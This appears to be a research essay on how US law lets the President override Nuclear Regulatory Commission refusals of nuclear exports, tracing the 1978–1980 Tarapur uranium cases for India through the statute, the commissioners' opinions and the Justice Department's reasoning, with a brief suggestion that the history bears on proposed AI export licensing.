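# Presidential override of Nuclear Regulatory Commission export refusals: the Tarapur fuel case and its lessons for AI export licensing

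## Tarapur, India's 1974 test and the 1978 export law

An American company that wants to sell nuclear fuel abroad needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the Commission), the five-member federal body that also regulates the country's civilian reactors. If the Commission cannot find that an export meets the legal conditions, the President may authorise it anyway by executive order, and Congress then has a set period to object. Jimmy Carter used this power twice, in 1978 and 1980, both times to send uranium to two power reactors at Tarapur, on the Indian coast north of Bombay.

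In May 1980 all five commissioners concluded that they could not license two shipments totalling about 40 tonnes of uranium, because the law by then required India to open all its peaceful nuclear plants to international inspectors and India had refused. Carter authorised the shipments in June, and the Senate let his order stand by 48 votes to 46. The Commission had deadlocked 2–2 over an earlier shipment in 1978, though some accounts wrongly date the deadlock to 1980. Both cases are relevant to a current proposal for an independent body to license exports of advanced AI, since its refusals might have little effect if a President could override them.

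### Uranium, plutonium and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most power reactors, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, a threshold Congress set in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (the 1978 Act). Tarapur's fuel was far below it. The State Department's *Export License Application Analysis* (1980) put the later of the two disputed shipments at no more than 2.71%. Making a bomb from such uranium would require enriching it much further, usually to around 90%.

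The worry was that the used fuel could supply plutonium for bombs. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel with intensely radioactive waste until someone dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. A country that can do this, which is called reprocessing, can obtain material for a weapon without an enrichment plant. Victor Gilinsky, one of the five commissioners, wrote in May 1980 that India already held 200 tons of American fuel from Tarapur, from which it could separate more than a ton of plutonium. A simple bomb takes several kilograms. Gilinsky's opinion is among the papers that the US Senate published with its hearings *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980).

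Safeguards are the check on this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires a plant's operator to record every receipt, movement, loss and stock of nuclear material. Its inspectors then compare the records with what they find, helped by cameras and seals. These checks are meant to detect any diversion of material to bombs, but inspectors cannot physically stop it.

In 1980, safeguards covered Tarapur and other material that India had bought abroad, but not several plants that India had built itself. An inspector could therefore confirm that the American uranium was where it should be and still know nothing about plutonium from an Indian-built reactor elsewhere. Full-scope safeguards close that gap by covering all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not they involve imports. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) use the more recent name, comprehensive safeguards, in *Nuclear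 Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress.

### The 1963 agreement

General Electric supplied the two Tarapur reactors, which together produced about 380 megawatts of electricity. The United States and India signed an agreement on their fuel on 8 August 1963, which the IAEA reprinted in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). The US Atomic Energy Commission would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. India would fuel the station only with uranium bought from the Commission and plutonium produced from that uranium. The agreement took effect on 25 October 1963 and ran for thirty years, to 1993.

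In return, India guaranteed that it would not use the material or equipment for atomic weapons or any other military purpose. India also agreed not to transfer them to another country without American consent, and to reprocess the spent fuel in India only if both governments determined that safeguards could work at the plant. American officials had the right to inspect at first, and the IAEA took over inspections in January 1971 under a three-way agreement.

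India had tied its obligations to the fuel supply from the start. It had the article on safeguards state that India accepted them on the reactors, as distinct from the uranium, because the station would run only on American fuel. By 1980 Indian officials had drawn the broader conclusion that India's obligations would end if the fuel stopped. The two countries also disagreed about India's rights once the agreement expired. India held that from 1993 it could use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a brief for the American side, argued that India would have no such right.

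The agreement defined an "atomic weapon" as a device whose principal purpose was use as a weapon, or the development or testing of one. This definition became important because a government that said it was exploding a nuclear device to move earth or to learn engineering could argue that it had not made a weapon.

### The explosion of May 1974

India made that argument in May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-built research reactor in India, not from Tarapur. It used American heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so the reactor could run on natural uranium. Canada and the United States had supplied the reactor and the water without safeguards, on an understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes.

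Accounts differ slightly on whether the device used American material. The State Department wrote in a 1980 fact sheet for the US Senate that it "most likely" involved some American heavy water, while Senator John Glenn, who chaired the first day of the hearings, treated the point as settled. Glenn added that Washington had warned India in writing four years before the test not to use American material in any explosive. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified the same day, recalled that Indian officials had called the device entirely Indian and that the State Department had at first supported the claim. If Rowen's account is right, it helps explain why some in Congress were reluctant to leave such judgments to the department.

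After the test, the United States asked India to clarify its promise about Tarapur. India assured it in writing that the station's fuel, and any plutonium from it, would be used only for the station's needs unless both governments agreed otherwise. This resolved the ambiguity of the word "weapon" for Tarapur but did not cover the Indian plants outside safeguards.

The test changed American policy more broadly. Martinez's *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) says the spread of nuclear weapons had until then been marginal to the Nixon administration's foreign policy. A month after the explosion, Nixon announced a plan to supply reactor technology to Egypt and Israel, which alarmed foreign policy experts further. The United States also set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries with common rules, which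 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012) describes as a direct response to the test. Carter took up proliferation in his 1976 campaign and supported a new export law once in office.

Glenn, the law's main sponsor in the Senate, later called the Indian test a prime motivation for it. India had used items supplied for peaceful purposes to make an explosive, and the only barrier had been a promise that the two sides interpreted differently.

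### A licensor outside the State Department

Export licensing moved to a new agency before Congress wrote the 1978 law. The Atomic Energy Commission had promoted nuclear power, regulated it and, as the Tarapur agreement shows, sold the fuel. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its licensing work, including exports, went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and its research and promotion went elsewhere. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that changes in American procedure since 1975 had delayed some deliveries (*Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981).

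The 1978 Act kept the new arrangement. The State Department negotiates the agreements under which nuclear trade takes place, and the Commission licenses the reactors and fuel exported under them, according to Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022). In an opinion on one of the Tarapur applications, Gilinsky and his fellow commissioner Peter Bradford wrote that Congress had meant to separate the Commission's job of applying the criteria in the law from the wider judgment that belongs to the President and Congress. On their reading, the Commission could not deny an export. It could only find the criteria met or send the case to the President.

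Gilinsky and Bradford opposed the Tarapur exports, so they were not neutral in interpreting the Act. But the papers in the 1980 case support their view that judging the legal criteria is hard to combine with conducting foreign policy. The State Department reviewed each criterion and found that all the applicable ones were met. A few pages later in the same analysis, it argued that withholding the fuel would strain relations with India and create openings for America's adversaries. That argument may well have been right, but it has no bearing on whether India had accepted the safeguards that the law required. A department responsible for relations with India has an obvious interest in finding both that the criteria are met and that the export is good policy, an interest that a body without diplomatic responsibilities does not share.

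### The Act of 10 March 1978

Carter signed the Act on 10 March 1978. It promised that the United States would be a reliable supplier of fuel to countries with sound policies against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it directed the Commission to authorise exports "on a timely basis" once they met the legal requirements. Congress hoped that secure supplies would make stricter safeguards easier to accept and would discourage countries from building their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the Act in 1981 and doubted that the assurances were much of an incentive.

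The 1978 law required the United States to stop nuclear exports to any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status that exploded a nuclear device after 10 March 1978, unless the President decided otherwise. India's 1974 test came before that date, so it did not trigger the cut-off. Tarapur's American fuel supply was at risk because the law also required full-scope safeguards.

The administration and Congress had fought over that demand. Carter's officials wanted to write full-scope safeguards into new agreements with other countries and make them a condition of export only later. The bills in Congress would have imposed the condition on everyone after eighteen months. Joseph Nye, then a State Department official, called this a "guillotine", and the administration feared it would drive customers to other suppliers. James Michel, the department's deputy legal adviser, described the resulting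 compromise in a memorandum for the 1980 hearings. Congress made it easier for the President to waive the condition, required a vote of both houses instead of one to block a waiver, and tied the deadline to the date of an application. Michel was arguing that the condition did not apply to the Tarapur shipments, so he had reason to stress how much Congress had conceded. Still, Congress had reason to expect that India would become the test case, because a House committee reporting on an earlier version of the bill had named India and South Africa as the countries the condition would affect most.

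In the final Act, Section 127 sets six criteria for an export. IAEA safeguards must cover the exported material, earlier exports under the same agreement and any plutonium produced from them. The recipient may not use any of it for a nuclear explosive device or for research on one, which rules out even a "peaceful" explosion. The recipient must also protect the material physically and get American approval before transferring it to another country or reprocessing it. The sixth criterion extends these conditions to plants built with exported enrichment or reprocessing technology, which the Tarapur shipments did not include. Section 128 also requires full-scope safeguards in countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status. An export was exempt from this requirement if the applicant had filed by 10 September 1979 and the first shipment would take place before 10 March 1980. The President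 could also waive the requirement if refusing the export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security.

Both 1980 applications met the filing date, but neither shipment had left by 10 March 1980. The State Department and the Commission disagreed about whether that mattered.

India rejected all of this. Narasimha Rao told the Lok Sabha that an American statute could not apply retroactively to a valid agreement with the force of a treaty. The 1963 agreement gives this argument some support. Its article on equipment and other non-fuel items makes American exports subject to US licence requirements, but its article on fuel has no such wording and leaves the terms of delivery to a separate contract. The United States replied that domestic law bound the government regardless of what it had promised in 1963. For two years American negotiators urged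 India to put its remaining plants under safeguards, and India refused.

Three Tarapur cases came before the Commission under the new law. The first arrived within weeks of Carter's signature.

| Year | Fuel | What the Commission did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | One shipment | Tied 2–2 in April, so it issued no licence and referred the case to the President | Carter authorised the export |
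| 1979 | 16,804 kg of uranium | Issued a licence on 23 March | No presidential order was needed |
| 1980 | Two shipments of 19,858.8 kg each | All five commissioners found on 16 May that they could not license the fuel, and referred the case to the President | Carter authorised the exports in June; the Senate let the order stand, 48–46 |

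## How an export application passes from the State Department to the Commission and the President

All three applications went through the procedure in Section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act. The State Department gives the executive branch's view of an export, the Commission decides whether it meets the legal criteria, and the President can authorize it if the Commission refuses or takes too long. Congress has hardly changed this procedure since 1978, so a President today has the same override power that Carter had. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures* list two amendments, one updating the name of a House committee and one removing the head of an arms control agency that was about to close.

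### The executive-branch judgment

An exporter applies to the Commission, which forwards the application to the State Department. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce also review it. Under the current text of Section 126 (*42 USC 2155*), the Commission cannot issue a licence until the Secretary of State notifies it that the export "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". This is a fairly low bar, because State does not have to show that the export would bring any benefit.

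The State Department has sixty days from receiving the application. The Secretary can take longer if the national interest requires it, but must then notify the foreign affairs committees of both houses. Section 126 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

Westinghouse applied in November 1976 to send a power reactor to the Philippines, and the executive branch backed the licence in December 1977. A month later State asked the Commission to wait while it studied the site, which lay in an earthquake zone near two American bases. This history comes from a later appeal over the same reactor, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981). Westinghouse sued over the delay in 1979, and within ten days State agreed to act within five weeks. The judge dismissed the case as unnecessary, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's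 *Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. Hendrie* (1979). State recommended the licence four weeks after the dismissal. The lawsuit seems to have ended the delay, but it left open whether a court can enforce the sixty-day limit.

State must address in its judgment how far the export meets the legal criteria and how far the recipient has kept to its agreement with the United States. It may also consider whether a licence would encourage the country to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or whether another supplier would impose the same conditions.

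The State Department's analysis of application XSNM-1569, the later of the two fuel applications in the 1980 case, relied mostly on India's promises and ended with a one-sentence formal judgment. State found the reprocessing criterion met because the 1963 agreement required a joint determination on safeguards before any reprocessing. It added that it had told India it could not yet make that determination for the Tarapur reprocessing plant. State was also concerned that Indira Gandhi's new government would not promise to refrain from nuclear explosions, but it did not think withholding the fuel would help.

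Many exports get much less attention. State can clear a whole category of exports at once if they are not significant for nuclear explosives. The Commission also issues general licences, which let companies export specified items without applying each time. Bowen (2017), in *Enabling Nuclear Innovation*, a study of American nuclear export controls, found that only some applications go to the commissioners or to the executive branch, depending on the application's risk or policy significance.

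These arrangements are in the Commission's export regulations, known as Part 110, which it has been revising under a 2025 executive order. The Commission said it aimed to streamline exports of reactor equipment and materials. In March 2026 its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gave June as the date for a final export rule. By July the planned date had moved to 1 September, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). A new rule could simplify how the Commission handles routine exports, but only Congress can change Section 126.

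### How the executive branch can block an export alone

The Commission cannot issue a licence without a favourable judgment from the State Department. Section 126 also lets the President override the Commission only after it has received that judgment. The executive branch can therefore stop an export that every commissioner believes meets the criteria. The requirement hardly limits the President, who can tell the Secretary of State to reconsider.

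In September 1981 Edlow International, the American company acting as India's agent, applied to export another 19,858.8 kilograms of uranium for Tarapur. The State Department eventually recommended denial. More than five years after Edlow applied, Peterson, an assistant director on the Commission's staff, informed the company by letter that the Commission was denying the licence (Peterson 1986). He cited a rule in Part 110 under which the Commission denies any application that the executive branch does not support. He did not mention referring the case to the President, since there was no disagreement for the President to resolve.

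More recently, in August 2023, the Commission suspended the general licence for exporting enriched uranium, plutonium, natural uranium and some other materials to China for nuclear use. It acted on a determination by the executive branch (*Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Special Nuclear Material*). The order took effect immediately, so companies that had relied on the general licence had to stop shipping until they obtained a specific licence for the export (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Suspends General License for Exports of Most Materials to China*, 2023). This gave the executive branch a chance to block each application without banning all exports.

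The Commission had taken a similar step against Russia in May 2022 with its *Order Suspending General License Authority To Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2022), again after a determination by the executive branch. Its export page still listed both suspensions in 2026.

### What the Commission has to find

The Commission begins its review before State finishes its own. To issue a licence, it must find that the export meets the criteria in Section 127 or their equivalent, along with any other legal requirements. Section 126 requires it to base this finding on "a reasonable judgment of the assurances provided" and on other information available to the government. The commissioners can send people abroad to see how the IAEA applies safeguards, but they do not have to.

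The Commission's decision therefore depends heavily on how far the commissioners trust the recipient's promises. The State Department accepted India's written assurance about the Tarapur fuel as meeting the ban on explosive use. Commissioners Gilinsky and Bradford were less willing to rely on it. India tied its obligations to American supply, which the 1978 Act might soon cut off, and they questioned whether the assurance would still hold after that.

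If the Commission finds that an export meets all the requirements, it must grant the licence, even if the commissioners think the sale unwise. One requirement could involve policy judgment, because the Commission must be satisfied that the export would not be inimical to American defence and security. But the House committee that reported the 1978 bill expected any export that met the specific criteria to pass this test too, except in unusual circumstances.

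Section 126 also gives the Commission two shortcuts. It can make one finding for several similar exports to the same country, and it can rely on an earlier approval if it finds that nothing important has changed since.

Two later laws require notice to Congress of some licences but give it no vote on them. A 1998 law covers nuclear exports to non-NATO countries that the President has determined to have exploded a nuclear device. A 2024 law covers certain exports to countries that have not accepted newer IAEA inspection rules or an updated treaty on physical protection, but it exempts low-enriched fuel of the kind used at Tarapur.

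When State supports an export but the Commission cannot make the required findings, the Commission must publish its decision, reasons and any dissents, and send the application to the President. In the Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) on Tarapur, the commissioners wrote that their decision was not "a recommendation one way or the other". They had found only that the exports did not meet the criteria, and Carter had to decide whether to send the fuel anyway.

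### The President's two routes

After a referral, the President reviews the Commission's decision and may authorise the export by executive order, but must first determine that withholding the export would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives or would "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security". The President then sends Congress the order and an explanation of why the export should go ahead despite the Commission's decision. The export must wait for sixty days of continuous session, during which Congress can block it by concurrent resolution.

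The President has no deadline. Carter signed the 1978 order three days after the Commission's referral and took 34 days in 1980. Gilinsky noted that State had told the Commission before its 1980 ruling that Carter was prepared to authorise the fuel if the Commission did not. He objected that this amounted to ignoring the Commission's views on full-scope safeguards, whatever they turned out to be.

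The second half of the test is much broader than the first, because it allows a President to authorise an export for security reasons unrelated to the spread of nuclear weapons. Carter's 1978 order relied only on harm to non-proliferation objectives, while his 1980 order cited both grounds.

Presidents have routinely found the "seriously prejudicial" standard met for exports to the European Atomic Energy Community. The Community had not agreed to American control over reprocessing and retransfers, but Section 126 let exports to it continue if the President made the same determination every year. Carter and his successors did this in sixteen executive orders between 1980 and 1995. The orders suggest that the standard, though it sounds demanding, does little to restrain a President who wants an export to go ahead. They were not overrides, however, since the Commission had not refused anything.

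The other route applies when the Commission has not decided. If it has not finished within sixty days of receiving State's judgment, it must explain the delay to the applicant in writing. If it still has not finished after 120 days, the President may authorize the export by executive order. The President must find that further delay would be excessive, make the same determination as after a referral, and submit the order to Congress.

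The President must wait longer in two cases. If the Commission has opened proceedings for public participation, the wait lasts until sixty days after they end. If the Commission has sent the executive branch further concerns or requests for information within the first sixty days, the wait lasts until sixty days after the executive branch has fully answered. The commissioners can therefore gain time by asking questions early, but how much depends partly on how quickly State replies.

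For the other 1980 fuel application, XSNM-1379, State sent its favourable judgment on 28 March 1979, 512 days after Edlow had applied. The Commission soon asked further questions, and State answered on 5 July. Under these rules, Carter could have taken over the application from 3 September if that answer was complete and no public proceeding was open. The Commission asked for more information on 15 August, after a change of leadership in India, but this was 140 days after the judgment, too late to extend the wait.

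Carter did not use the opportunity, and both of his overrides followed referrals from the Commission. If he had used it in September 1979, he could have authorised the shipment six months before the 10 March 1980 cut-off and might have avoided the dispute over whether full-scope safeguards applied to it.

### Whether the export criteria bind the President

After the Commission's refusal in May 1980, the White House counsel asked the Justice Department whether the requirement for full-scope safeguards also limited the President. John Harmon, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, replied on 6 June in *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (1980). He concluded that the requirement, in Section 128, bound only the Commission, and added in a footnote that the same was true of Section 127. The President had only to meet the test in Section 126.

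Harmon argued mainly from the structure of the law. Section 126 gives the President a separate test to apply when the Commission cannot find that an export meets the criteria. He thought that holding the President to the same criteria would be incompatible with this role. He developed the point only briefly, but it is a strong one. If the criteria also bound the President, an override would be lawful only when the Commission had applied them wrongly, and the separate test would have little purpose.

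He also cited earlier statements by Commission members, including Gilinsky and Bradford, that the criteria did not constrain the President. He quoted a House report that described the procedure as a way to settle disagreements between the executive branch and the Commission.

Harmon acknowledged that there is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. Congress wrote in Section 127 that the criteria "will govern exports" from the United States, without limiting this to exports licensed by the Commission. Section 128 is even more categorical, providing that "no such export shall be made" without full-scope safeguards. The same House report stated that the criteria would apply uniformly to all American nuclear exports.

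Section 128 also has its own waiver. Harmon did not really explain why Congress wrote this second exception if the President could always get around full-scope safeguards through Section 126. One possible reason is that the waiver comes earlier and lets the Commission issue the licence itself, so the case never needs to go to the President for an override.

Harmon's reading seems hard to avoid for Section 127, which has no waiver. If its criteria bound the President, he could not approve most of the exports referred to him. Harmon's case is weaker for Section 128, where the President had another way to make an exception.

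In 1979, Gilinsky and Bradford wrote that the Section 127 criteria did not apply to the President's decision. But in his opinion of 16 May 1980, Gilinsky wrote that the Tarapur fuel could be exported only if Carter waived the full-scope safeguards requirement and Congress let the waiver stand. Bradford largely agreed. Harmon cited their earlier opinions but not Gilinsky's 1980 opinion.

The two sections use nearly the same test, and Gilinsky cited the one in Section 126, so the practical difference was smaller than it looks. He and Harmon mainly disagreed about what Carter had to admit. In Gilinsky's view, Carter would be exempting India from the central requirement of the 1978 Act. Harmon told the White House that Carter did not need to decide whether the requirement applied, and could even justify the export by arguing that it was within the spirit of the grace period. Harmon called the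 Commission's contrary interpretation "irrelevant" to the President's authority.

Harmon was a government lawyer advising the White House, so his opinion lacked the force of a court ruling. But it gave Carter a legal justification for authorising the shipments without conceding that he was making an exception for India.

### How an override differs from a waiver

The President's waiver and override powers are easy to confuse because their wording is similar. A waiver, issued before the Commission decides, lets it skip the full-scope safeguards requirement. The Commission must still check everything else, and it can still refuse the licence. If the President uses the override instead, he authorises the export himself and the exporter needs no licence.

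| | Section 128 waiver | Section 126 override |
|---|---|---|
| When the President acts | Before the Commission decides | After a referral, or after at least 120 days without a decision |
| Effect on the criteria | Lifts only the full-scope safeguards requirement | On the Justice Department's reading, none of the criteria apply |
| Who authorises the export | The Commission, if the export meets the other criteria | The President |
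| What Congress reviews | The first licence for that country under the waiver | The executive order |

Four days before the commissioners ruled, the Commission's general counsel advised them in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (Bickwit, 1980) that Carter had not issued a waiver. In his view, they therefore had to apply the full-scope requirement to both fuel applications.

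Waiving the full-scope requirement would probably not have been enough. The Commission also concluded that the fuel applications did not satisfy Section 127, because of unusual features of the 1963 agreement with India. It would therefore still have been unable to issue the licences, and Carter needed an override to send the fuel.

### How far courts review these decisions

The 1981 appeal over the Philippine reactor is the closest a court came to these questions in this period. Environmental groups argued that the Commission should have examined the reactor's risks to people in the Philippines, including 32,000 American service members at nearby bases. The Commission had considered only effects on American territory and on areas that belong to no country, such as the high seas.

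The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the licences. Judge Wilkey held that it was the court's job to interpret the law, but he read it as allowing the Commission to defer to the executive branch on security. He described the Commission as a useful independent check on technical findings and warned it against duplicating the executive branch's strategic judgments. He wrote that the President "has the last word on nuclear exports".

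No other judge joined his opinion. Judge Robinson thought the Commission should have reviewed the effects abroad, but he deferred to the agency and voted to uphold the licences. The third judge took no part. The Environmental Law Reporter records two votes for the same result but no agreed interpretation of the law. The decision is better evidence of judges' reluctance to interfere than of what the Commission must examine.

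The case also concerned a licence that the Commission had granted with the executive branch's support. A challenge to an override would probably be harder to win, because Section 126 makes the export depend on what the President determines about non-proliferation and security. The section explicitly bars judicial review only of the Commission's choice not to use the shortcut for unchanged circumstances.

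Opponents of an export can have trouble getting a formal hearing. In 1976, before the present procedure existed, environmental groups tried to intervene in the licensing of Tarapur fuel. The Commission ruled that they lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the case, and refused them a trial-type hearing. It agreed instead to hold a more general hearing on policy, as described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Attack NRC's Nuclear Fuel Export Licensing*.

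### The clock on one Tarapur application

Application XSNM-1569 took 404 days to get from Edlow's filing to the vote in the Senate. State accounted for almost two-thirds of that time.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Time allowed by Section 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edlow applied | 17 August 1979 | – | – |
| State gave a favourable judgment | 7 May 1980 | 264 | 60 days, unless the Secretary allowed more |
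| The Commission refused and referred the case | 16 May 1980 | 9 | The President could step in after 120 days, with exceptions |
| Carter signed the order | 19 June 1980 | 34 | No limit |
| The Senate voted | 24 September 1980 | 97 | 60 days of continuous session |

The Commission took nine days, but it had been considering the almost identical application XSNM-1379 for much longer, and its lawyers had already analysed the full-scope safeguards deadline. The Senate could still vote after 97 days because the sixty-day count excludes longer recesses.

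The State Department could reply much faster when less was at stake. On 14 March 1980 the Commission asked the department for its views on exporting about $20,000 worth of pump parts for Tarapur, according to the U.S. Executive Branch's letter on that application. The department replied sixty days later, on 13 May.

If State had met the sixty-day limit on the fuel application, the Commission would have had State's judgment by 16 October 1979, almost five months before the cut-off for shipments on 10 March 1980. That might have left enough time to license and ship the fuel before full-scope safeguards became an issue. Bickwit considered whether the Commission could correct the delay by backdating the licences to 9 March. He advised against it because the executive branch had spent those months negotiating with India over safeguards, so the delay was not a clerical error.

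## The Commission's three Tarapur decisions: a tie, an approval and a refusal

In June 1980 five environmental and scientific groups told the Senate that the Commission had "denied" licences for Tarapur fuel in both 1978 and 1980. Their statement, printed in the U.S. Senate hearings, also quoted Commissioner John Ahearne's opinion "approving the 1978 export". Ahearne joined the Commission only after the 1978 vote and wrote that opinion in 1979. The groups were evidently mixing up the cases while the last one was still open.

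"Denied" can describe three different outcomes. In a tie, no majority makes the findings that a licence requires, and the Commission as a body reaches no conclusion about the export. In a refusal, a majority concludes that it cannot find the legal criteria met. A recommendation against the export would go further by advising the President not to send the fuel. The Commission tied over Tarapur in 1978, approved a licence in 1979 and refused in 1980, but did not recommend against the export in any of these cases.

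### April 1978: two votes each way

The first application, XSNM-1060, was for 7,638 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It reached the Commission in early 1977, more than a year before the 1978 Act, according to *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, Carter's message to Congress on his first override. The State Department supported the application. On 20 April 1978, about six weeks after Carter signed the Act, the four commissioners then in office split 2–2. Gilinsky and Bradford would not make the required findings, while Joseph Hendrie, the chairman, and Richard Kennedy were willing to.

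The commissioners disagreed about whether India's promises would outlast the supply of American fuel, which the new Act might end in two years. If they did not, the inspections, the ban on explosive use and the American veto over reprocessing could all lapse, for the fuel already in India as well as for the new shipment. Gilinsky and Bradford thought such uncertain promises could not satisfy Section 127.

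They restated the argument in a 1979 opinion, which is filed with the memorandum by Bickwit, the Commission's general counsel. They wrote that India could have removed the difficulty by promising that the protections would continue whatever happened to the agreement, but it had not done so.

Gilinsky and Bradford also thought India was wrong about the law. Its 1966 contract to buy the fuel required it to comply with American law, including later changes in the rules on supply, and a 1971 amendment required it to obtain any necessary licences. On their reading, if India rejected full-scope safeguards, it would be the one out of compliance, and the United States would owe it no fuel until that changed. This is a fairly good answer to India's complaint that Congress had changed the deal after the fact. It does less to address the practical worry, since the spent fuel was in India and would stay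 there whoever was right about the law.

Hendrie and Kennedy relied on the grace period. According to Hendrie's later summary, they argued in a 1979 opinion that Congress had expected exports to India to continue while the governments negotiated over safeguards. Carter likewise wrote in his message that the Act allowed exports during this period even if it was uncertain whether the country would ever agree to full-scope safeguards. He added that he had "the highest confidence" in India's commitments.

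Hendrie and Kennedy probably had the better argument at this stage. Congress had specifically expected the new condition to affect India, and the grace period would have been of little use to India if a possible cut-off in 1980 already made its promises inadequate in 1978. Gilinsky and Bradford could reply that a referral did not stop the fuel, because the President could still send it.

The Commission acts by a majority vote of the members present, so two votes out of four were not enough to make the findings required for a licence, and it referred the case to President Carter on 24 April. Carter wrote that before the 1978 Act there had been no clear way to resolve such a deadlock. Carter (1978) authorised the export three days later in *Executive Order 12055*.

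A tie therefore has the same procedural effect as a unanimous refusal. But a President can defend an override more easily after a tie, because half of the voting commissioners have agreed that the export meets the criteria.

### March 1979: the approval

The next application, XSNM-1222, was for 16,804 kilograms, more than twice as much. The Commission approved it 3–2 on 23 March 1979, five days before the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The four commissioners who had tied in 1978 each voted as before, and Ahearne, who had since filled the fifth seat, cast the deciding vote.

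A month earlier the general counsel's office had advised that Congress wanted exports to continue during the grace period, with two exceptions. The Commission could decline to approve an export if the recipient was already breaking its obligations, or might do so before the period ended. It could also decline if changes in circumstances since the Act passed had made compliance significantly less likely.

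Ahearne looked for signs of progress and said their absence would have counted against the export. He found them in the policy of Morarji Desai, India's prime minister since 1977, who had publicly renounced further nuclear explosions. Ahearne wrote that India was the only country to have exploded a nuclear device and then turned away from nuclear weapons. He contrasted Desai's government, which had acted "responsibly and courageously", with the previous one under Indira Gandhi. His opinion was about thirty pages long, and he later described the decision as very close.

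Gilinsky and Bradford dissented on the same grounds as before, which they thought had become stronger. Exports to Tarapur would have to stop within a year unless India changed its policy, and the State Department had called a presidential waiver "highly unlikely". They did not think Congress wanted the Commission to ignore the risk that all American fuel in India would soon be beyond American control. Sending the case to Carter would have been unusual, since by their count the Commission had referred only one of more than a hundred major export applications.

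Section 127 does not mention progress towards American goals or the character of a prime minister. Ahearne had some reason to consider them, because a promise is worth more from a government that seems likely to keep it. But this made his finding depend on who governed India, and Desai left office a few months later.

### May 1980: seven applications in one order

The order of 16 May 1980, CLI-80-18, covered two shipments of fuel and five sets of replacement parts. The Commission issued it eight days after the State Department's final views arrived. On 9 May, Shea (1980), in *Proposed Exports of Fuel and Components to Tarapur*, recommended on behalf of the staff that the Commission refer all the pending applications to the President. He wrote that State's new information did not include adequate further assurances from India. He did not go through the criteria one by one, because State wanted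 a quick decision and earlier staff papers had covered the issues.

The formal vote was 4–0. Kennedy missed the meeting, but the order records that he would have voted for it. Ahearne, by then chairman, told the Senate that the vote was "5 to 0", which is accurate as a count of the commissioners' views.

The records give different filing dates for Edlow's first fuel application, XSNM-1379. The original NRC order and the State Department analysis of the second application both give 1 November 1977. Carter's message, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), gives September 1978. The Commission reissued its order on 9 June 1980 with the date corrected to 20 September 1978, which agrees with Carter's message. Counting from that date, State took 189 days to give its first favourable judgment on XSNM-1379, rather than the 512 days implied by the earlier date.

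Both dates fall before the September 1979 filing deadline, so the correction does not affect the dispute over the grace period. But it means Edlow filed both fuel applications after the 1978 Act became law. India therefore knew about the full-scope condition when its agent applied.

### The dispute over "would occur"

Edlow had filed both fuel applications before the deadline of 10 September 1979. The full-scope condition still applied to them if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980, and neither shipment had left by then. The question was whether "would occur" referred to the date the applicant planned to ship the fuel or the date it could actually be shipped.

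State thought the planned shipping date was decisive. XSNM-1569, for example, proposed shipping in February 1980. State had given the Commission only a brief statement of this view, and Michel, State's deputy legal adviser, set out the argument in June, after the Commission had ruled.

Michel pointed out that the condition covered an application that "is filed" after one date, but an export that "would occur" after another. The different verb forms suggested to him that the second date was not a fixed deadline. The Senate committee had said the provision was meant to prevent a rush of last-minute applications for fuel that countries would not need for years. Each Tarapur application covered about one year's supply, and Michel saw no sign that India was trying to evade the law. The shipments were late because the American government had taken so long, and he thought it harsh to make India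 bear the consequences.

The Commission looked to the date of the actual export. It found repeated statements in the Act's history that the condition would take effect on a definite date, and it cited Nye's description of this as a "guillotine". It also objected that under State's reading the executive branch could delay its views on an application for years and still avoid the condition. Bickwit cited an exporter that had applied in 1975 to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa, an application on which State had still not given its views. If State approved the export in 1985, its reading would allow the uranium to go without full-scope safeguards.

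Michel reasonably replied that Nye had used the word "guillotine" to criticise an earlier bill, which Congress then changed, so it was weak evidence of what the final Act meant. But in May 1978, when he defended Carter's first override, Nye told Congress that the final Act required a recipient to have full-scope safeguards within two years as a condition of American supply "after that time". This is hard to reconcile with the position the State Department took in 1980.

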